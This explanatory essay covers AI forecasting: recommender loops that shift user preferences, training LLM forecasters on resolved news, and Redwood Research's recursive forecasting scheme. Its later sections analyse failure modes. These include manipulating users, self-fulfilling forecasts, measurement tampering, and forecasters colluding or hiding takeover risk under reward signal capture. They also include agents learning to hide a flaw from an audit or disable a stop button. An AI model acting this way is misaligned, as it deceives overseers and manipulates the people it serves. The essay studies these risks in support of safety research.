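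An operator could keep the data current by serving a small group of users with the original policy and fitting the predictor only to them. The predictions would reflect changes in taste, but they would still be forecasts of engagement with the original policy making all the later choices. This would reduce engagement somewhat in that group, and the predictions would be wrong for everyone else. For a hooked user who sees bait, the predicted value would be 6 points, when the running system would earn 12.

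The service would also miss improvements that depend on following up. Suppose "bait" is the first lesson of a Spanish course, which a beginner finds slightly dull, and "hooked" means that she now enjoys the lessons and is bored by news. The numbers and the loop's behaviour are the same, but many people would be happy with the result. Carroll and colleagues make this point with two mathematically identical examples. In one, a system turns a man into a conspiracy theorist who then wants more conspiracy theories. In the other, an AI trainer nudges a tired woman to exercise, and she is glad of the nudges once she has more energy. The rewards are the same in both cases, so a rule that prevents the first also prevents the second.

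Shortening the period that the metric covers weakens the loop without breaking it. Influence has less time to raise the score, but the metric can also miss the harm that influence does. Suppose misleading headlines earn 3 points on the first visit and, because the reader is disappointed, only 1 point on each later visit. Honest headlines earn 2 points every visit. A one-visit metric favours the misleading headlines, by 3 to 2, and a three-visit metric favours the honest ones, by 6 to 5. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. They also prove, for a simple class of cases where preferences change irreversibly, that a long enough horizon always makes influence worthwhile if the changed user gives more reward on average.

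Another approach is to keep refitting the predictor but have it predict how the user would have valued each item before the recommender influenced her. A neutral user values news at 2 and bait at 1. If the predictor uses those values even after she is hooked, bait never earns 4 and the recommender gains nothing by hooking her. It would show hooked users news, which would return them to neutral. The first difficulty is getting the data, because engagement logs record only how people react in their current state. The service would have to ask users what they want before it has influenced them, or infer it from people who have not used it.

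Original preferences can also be the wrong ones to serve. In the conspiracy example, if the service first learns the man's preferences after he has become a conspiracy theorist, the best policy by those preferences is to keep him one and to draw him back if he drifts away. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, and note that relearning his preferences from time to time may not help, since he would keep asking for the same thing. Serving original preferences can also mean influencing someone against his later wishes. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate the life once he has it. An assistant that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he rates every later step at −10.

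One of their proposals allows influence only when every version of the person that the system could bring about would prefer the result to having no system. That would let an assistant help someone stuck between two careers, if all her possible future selves agree that staying stuck is worst. In the conspiracy, poet and trainer examples, it would require the system to do nothing.

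## Training the forecaster itself: recursive forecasting

A recommender's forecaster learns from what users did over the next few days. An agent that plans a railway would need a forecaster to predict results ten years away. If that forecaster is a language model, developers have to train it too, and its forecasts will depend on what that training rewards.

### Learning from events that have already happened

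Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, train language models on questions about recent news. They call the method Foresight Learning, although its rewards come from observed outcomes. They take news articles published up to a cutoff date and generate yes-or-no questions about what happens next. The model reads articles from before the cutoff and gives a probability. A second model, whose weights stay fixed, reads later articles and decides whether the event happened. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) uses the same set-up. One of its questions is whether the Trump administration will announce before 1 March 2026 that it is suspending or ending its 50 per cent tariffs on Indian imports, and the model sees only news published up to 15 January.

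The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If the model answers 0.8, it gets −0.22 when the event happens and −1.61 when it doesn't. If the model's actual estimate is 0.8, its expected reward is −0.50 for answering 0.8 and −0.64 for exaggerating to 0.95. Scoring rules like this one, under which the honest answer always has the best expected score, are called strictly proper.

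Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, on 5,120 questions with cutoffs between July 2024 and January 2025, then tested it on later ones. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, its Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the result (0 or 1), so lower is better. Answering 50 per cent every time scores 0.25, so the model was hardly better than that before this training. A model about seven times as large, without this training, scored 0.211.

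A forecaster trained this way gains nothing by influencing events, because they were over before training began. The main shortcut left is to remember the answer, so Turtel and colleagues use only events from after the model's original training data ends. Economists who test language models on old data have the same worry, and Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) designed tests to detect such recall in *Fake Date Tests*. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) uses forecasting as its benchmark task partly because an agent's predictions cannot change a replay of real news. The agents updated their forecasts daily through a replay of January to March 2026. The best, GPT 5.5, named the right outcome as most likely on only 25 per cent of the questions, which had no list of answers to choose from.

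### Questions that resolve too late

The questions in Foresight Learning resolve within days or several weeks. Levy (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* that scoring forecasts of a distant election means waiting years. Replaying old news can shorten this wait, but only up to a point. To score a ten-year forecast today, a developer would need a model that has seen nothing from the past ten years, and such a model would be far weaker than the one she wants to use. These limits favor short questions. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes questions each day about events resolving the next, because this shortens the wait for a result.

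A developer could reward the reasoning behind a forecast before the event resolves. According to *OracleProto* (2026), the developers of a forecasting system called Echo have described training of this kind. The risk is that the model learns to write reasoning that looks good. Arun's post *Recursive forecasting* (Redwood Research, April 2026) illustrates this with a fictional model called Requiem. Its forecasts for the next month are excellent because training scored them against events. Its three-month forecasts come with more polished arguments but are often wrong, because training scored them on how convincing they looked.

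Levy scored forecasts against other forecasts. He gave small models a news summary for each of the 512 most traded yes-or-no questions on the prediction market Polymarket and rewarded them for matching the current price. A model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from −1.66 to about −0.42 on a score where higher is better, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, scored −0.62 without this training. The questions had not resolved, so training needed no outcomes.

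When Levy trained models on past questions and rewarded their forecasts based on the actual results, they ended up answering 50 per cent to everything. He attributed this to noise in single outcomes. For example, the right forecast for rolling a six is one in six, but a model that gives it scores poorly whenever a six comes up. Market prices are less affected by this kind of luck.

Levy later added that a detail of his training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), had weakened the outcome-based results. GRPO samples several answers to one question and rewards each according to how far it beats the group's average. The usual version then divides that difference by the spread of rewards in the group. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this division can change the probability the model is trained to give.

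Suppose the right answer is 0.8 and the model's answers vary slightly around it. Under a squared-error score, the rewards in the group spread out four times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does. Dividing by the spread stops the rare failures from counting for more, which moves the model's target from 0.8 to about 0.94 by Ye and colleagues' formula. Turtel and colleagues skip the division, as do Ye and colleagues in their main runs, so outcomes can train a forecaster despite the noise if they arrive in time.

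### A chain of monthly forecasts

Redwood Research's idea of chaining short forecasts for models that do not care about distant rewards is what Arun calls recursive forecasting. The developer asks the model to predict its own next forecast, and scores only the last forecast against the event. In Arun's example, a developer wants to know in August who will win an election on 7 November:

1. On 7 August, she asks the model what it will forecast on 7 September about its own forecast of 7 October.
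2. On 7 September, she asks what it will forecast on 7 October. She scores the August answer against this one.
3. On 7 October, she asks who will win, and scores the September answer against the reply.
4. On 7 November, she scores the October answer against the result.

With made-up answers and a squared-error score, the chain might look like this for a candidate who wins:

| Forecast made on | Answer | Scored against | Squared error |
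|---|---|---|---|
| **7 August** | 0.55 | September's answer, 0.62 | 0.0049 |
| **7 September** | 0.62 | October's answer, 0.70 | 0.0064 |
| **7 October** | 0.70 | The result, 1 | 0.09 |

Each forecast is scored within a month, so a model that optimizes only for reward over the next month has an incentive to forecast well at every date.

Working backwards from October shows that the August answer is still a forecast of the election. In October, the best answer is the candidate's real chance of winning, given what the model knows. In September, the best answer is the average of the possible October answers. If a debate is equally likely to leave the October answer at 0.8 or 0.4, the model should answer 0.6 in September, which is also the candidate's chance of winning before the debate. By the same reasoning, the best August answer is the candidate's chance of winning given what the model knows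 in August.

The model might expect its October self to make a mistake, and so build that mistake into its earlier answers. Arun replies that the October self would have a reason to avoid any mistake the model can foresee. This reply assumes that the later model can spot the mistake as well as the earlier model can.

A forecaster that can make good long-term predictions but has had no reason to might improve as soon as the developer explains the rules. Arun therefore presents the method mainly as a way to get a model to use abilities it already has, and thinks it might work before any training on the chain. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment testing this.

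Ye and colleagues came closest to recursive forecasting. They trained a model on 1,028 events, asking about most of them on several dates, and it learned more than a model trained on one date per event. But they scored every forecast against the final result, so they couldn't score any forecast until the outcome was known. In one version, the model passed notes to itself from one date to the next, but training did not reward it for notes that improved later forecasts. Ye and colleagues leave that to future work.

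### Temporal difference learning

Recursive forecasting adapts temporal difference learning, a standard family of reinforcement learning methods that corrects each estimate of future reward using the next estimate. The rule is

V(s) ← V(s) + α·[ r + γ·V(s′) − V(s) ].

V(s) is the estimated value of the current state s, s′ is the next state, r is the reward received in moving from s to s′, and γ is the discount factor. The part in square brackets is the prediction error. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of this error added to V(s) at each update.

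In the election, V(s) is the August forecast and V(s′) the September one. There is no reward between them and no discounting, so r = 0 and γ = 1. With the answers above and α = 0.1, the August estimate moves from 0.55 to 0.55 + 0.1 × (0.62 − 0.55) = 0.557.

Each update passes information back by only one step. Suppose a model starts at 0.5 on all three dates and the candidate wins in a series of similar elections. After the first election, only the October estimate changes, rising to 0.55. After the second, the September estimate moves towards October's, to 0.505. The August estimate doesn't move until the third, when it reaches only 0.5005. A developer who wanted the chain to teach a model to forecast would need many questions. Arun is counting on a model that understands the rules to reason back from the last step by itself.

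The method lets a model with only short-term incentives make long-term forecasts. In the recommender loop, repeated refitting made a prediction include future engagement. Here, the chain of forecasts makes next month's score reflect a distant event. The forecaster is not rewarded for any particular election result, but its forecasts extend as far ahead as the chain does.

### How a small bias grows

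The argument about working backwards assumes that the model cares only about its score. Arun considers a model that also slightly prefers some answers, such as optimistic ones, and expects its later selves to share this preference.

Suppose the model adds a small bonus of b × p to its expected score, where p is its answer. If it expects the next forecast to average m, it maximises

−(p − m)² + b·p,

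up to a constant that does not depend on p. The slope of this expression is −2(p − m) + b, which is zero at p = m + b/2. Each forecast therefore sits b/2 above the one it predicts. With b = 0.04, the shift is 0.02 per step. If the event's real chance is 0.50, the last forecast is 0.52, the one before it 0.54, and the first of five forecasts is 0.60. A model making a single forecast with the same preference would answer 0.52.

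Arun notes that the bias compounds differently under the logarithmic score, where the same bonus multiplies the odds by roughly 1.04 at each step. Over five steps, that moves a forecast of 0.50 to about 0.55, and a rare event's forecast from 0.01 to about 0.012. The squared-error score would move the rare event's forecast to 0.11, so a developer asking about unlikely disasters has a good reason to prefer the logarithmic score, even though its bias becomes as large in a very long chain.

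Other errors do not build up. If the model doesn't know enough about the election, its October forecast is less accurate, but the earlier forecasts share that limitation without adding to it.

Training on the chain should remove the bias, since every biased answer produces a visible error at the next date. The speed depends on the noise. If honest forecasts typically move by 0.1 from one month to the next, a developer needs around 100 questions to tell a steady shift of 0.02 from chance. She needs about 2,500 if she compares the forecasts with final results of 0 or 1. Training can therefore correct most steps in the chain quickly, but a bias in the last step, which is checked against the final result, is as hard to find as in any ordinary forecast.

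### Forecasts that make themselves true

A published election forecast can change how people vote. The derivation so far assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event. If it does, the score rewards something else.

Suppose that whatever probability the forecaster publishes becomes the real one, because people act on it. If it answers 0.9, the event happens nine times in ten, and the expected squared error is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. If it answers 0.5, the expected squared error is 0.25. An answer of 0.99 would score even better than 0.9, and an answer of 0.1 would score the same as 0.9. The forecaster therefore improves its score by making the event more predictable, whether that makes it likely or unlikely.

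Checking the forecaster's record would not expose this, because events it gave a 90 per cent chance would happen 90 per cent of the time, as they should for an honest forecaster.

Arun imagines several AI companies using such a system to coordinate. Each company asks whether its competitors will keep to cautious schedules for the next six months, and the system forecasts that most will speed up. Each then concludes that it can't risk slowing down alone and speeds up, so the forecast comes true mainly because they all read it.

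This problem affects every kind of forecasting, whether or not it uses a chain. Training on past events removes the incentive during training, but Turtel and colleagues say they have not yet evaluated feedback from deployed forecasts. A developer might ask for a forecast of what would happen if nobody saw it, or build a forecaster whose decision rule ignores its own influence on others. Arun thinks both ideas have problems and would need changes to work here. The danger grows if the model also acts between forecasts, since it could then bring about the result it predicted. A developer could forbid it to do anything except forecast, but that would make it somewhat less useful.

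### Measurements and who controls them

Even a forecast that doesn't influence anything can go wrong at the last step of recursive forecasting, where the final forecast is compared with the actual outcome. Without that outcome, the model could give any answer, as long as its later answers agreed with it.

The result a developer records may differ from what she wants to know. In a standard illustration, a thief takes a diamond from a vault and puts a photograph of it in front of the security camera. AI researchers call this measurement tampering. A forecaster can also gain from a flawed measurement without tampering with it. In Arun's example, developers ask a forecaster which auditing technique will best catch misbehaving models. They will judge the answer by how often each technique catches test models that they have deliberately made misbehave. If technique A catches 90 of 100 test models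 but few real cases, while technique B catches 70 test models and most real cases, the forecaster scores better by recommending A.

The other danger is that someone else takes over the scoring before the question resolves, which Arun calls reward signal capture. Suppose developers ask whether AI systems will have seized control of the company by 2035, and the real chance is 25 per cent. If there is no takeover, 0 gets the best score. If there is one, the new controllers might reward forecasters who had answered 0 and so helped to hide the danger. So a forecaster that wants reward should answer 0 instead of 25 per cent.

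The chain carries that answer back to the start. A forecaster in 2027, whose own score the developers will certainly administer, is trying to match the forecast of 2028, which is trying to match the one after it. If the last forecaster will answer 0, so should all the others. Such a forecaster fails on exactly the question that developers may most want to ask. (Rewards paid long after the action could corrupt a forecaster too, even on questions that resolve before any takeover. Arun suspects that training might remove this tendency, because it costs the model reward.)

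Arun would use the method mostly for events that will probably resolve well before any takeover. Developers could also ask about early warning signs, such as the first failures of the safeguards that contain an AI system. These signs would have to appear early enough that the forecaster still expects to receive and keep its reward. Otherwise, whoever took over could undo the training update, so the last forecaster would have no reason to care about it.

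### Swaying the next forecast, and agreeing with it

Each forecaster in the chain can also raise its score by changing the next answer. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, analyse this problem in markets that pay forecasters according to a later forecast because nobody can check the outcome. They measure a forecast by its cross-entropy with the later one, which is its expected logarithmic score if the later forecast is right, with the sign reversed so that lower is better.

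If both forecasters answer 0.5, they agree and the first one's cross-entropy is 0.69. If the first answers 0.9 and persuades the second to answer 0.85, they disagree slightly, but the cross-entropy is only 0.43. The first forecaster therefore gains by pushing the second towards certainty. Hiding the first forecaster's answer from the second doesn't solve the problem, because the first then scores better by moving its answer towards what everybody already believes.

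Srinivasan and colleagues address this by giving the later forecaster much more independent information, so that one misleading answer hardly affects its forecast. The largest effect such an answer can have shrinks by at least a fixed proportion with each new piece of information. If each piece cuts it by a tenth, 22 pieces cut it to about a tenth. In their market, people forecast in turn and the market closes at a random moment. The last few forecasters get a flat fee, and everyone else is paid according to the final forecast. With enough people between a forecaster and the end, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to lie.

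A month of news might do the same for an election chain. But Srinivasan and colleagues assume fully rational people who start from the same beliefs and each hold separate information, while the forecasters in Arun's chain are versions of one model. They may share blind spots, and later ones may read earlier ones' notes. Goel and colleagues saw agents treat lessons they had written in their own memory as established facts and then make overconfident mistakes. Forecasts that share an error agree with each other, so the score would reward the error until the event resolved.

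The versions could also collude by settling on an answer that makes the score easy to earn. Suppose all five forecasts in a chain are 0.5, regardless of the news. The first four score perfectly, and the last has an expected squared error of 0.25. If the model instead forecasts honestly, starting at 0.5 and typically moving by 0.1 at each step, the first four have an expected squared error of 0.01 each and the last has 0.21. The total is 0.25 in both cases, so colluding only moves error to the last forecaster. That forecaster could reduce its expected error by 0.04 by answering honestly. If it cares only about its own score, it will do so, and the agreement will fail from the last forecast backward. Versions that care about one another's scores also gain nothing from this particular agreement, because the total is the same. Arun is unsure how serious collusion would be, and thinks that a model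 would find it hard to shape the world by answering one question repeatedly, unless its forecasts had a lot of influence.

The scheme also depends on the model trusting that its answer will be scored later. A model that thinks it is in a test, and that nobody will come back to score its answer, has no reason to be accurate. It may aim for whatever a grader would like today, as Requiem did. Occasional scoring might be almost as good as scoring every time. If the model expects a score one time in ten and nothing otherwise, its best answer is unchanged, because every possible reward shrinks by the same factor. That stops being true if it expects an immediate judge the other nine times. Developers would therefore need a record of scoring answers when they said they would. They would also need a model that cares about the later score, and one that mainly wants to please the person asking would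 not.

### Using the forecasts to train another agent

Arun warns against training another AI system to get favorable forecasts from such a chain, because the forecasts are likely to become much less reliable. A forecast-based reward trains a system in this way, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to use recursive forecasting to supply MONA with long-range approval.

The warning's example is a policy rewarded by a forecast of whether some AI system will look misaligned when people audit it. Suppose the agent can either fix a flaw in that system, which gives the system a 70 per cent chance of passing the audit, or hide the flaw, which gives it a 95 per cent chance. An accurate forecaster gives hiding the flaw a higher reward, so the agent learns to hide it, just as the earlier agent learned to disable its stop button. A person who reads the forecast before approving the action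 can ask why hiding the flaw scores so well, but nobody makes that check if the forecast goes directly into training.

Training on a forecast also favors actions that the forecaster overrates. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 equally good actions, and the forecaster's errors are random with a typical size of 0.1. The action with the highest forecast will be overrated by about 0.32 on average, even though the forecaster is unbiased. Someone who asks about only one action would usually be misled by far less.

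If the developer doesn't correct these mistakes, the agent learns to exploit them. The developer could correct them by scoring the forecaster on what happens after the agent acts, and then training the agent again on the improved forecasts. But the same loop turned a short-sighted recommender into a long-term planner, and here it would teach the forecaster to predict the agent's successful hacks.

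The correction would also miss the actions that the agent never takes. Suppose a routine repair always earns 10 points, while a new design earns 0 or 40 with equal probability, averaging 20. The forecaster can predict the repair perfectly, but any forecast for the new design will be off by at least 20 half of the time. If it forecasts 9 points for the new design, the agent chooses the repair, and nobody finds out that the forecast was wrong. A forecaster that is scored only on the actions taken therefore gets a better score by steering the agent towards predictable ones. The developer could sometimes have the agent take an action with a low forecast, as recommenders occasionally show a random item, but she would be reluctant to do so if the action might cause lasting harm.
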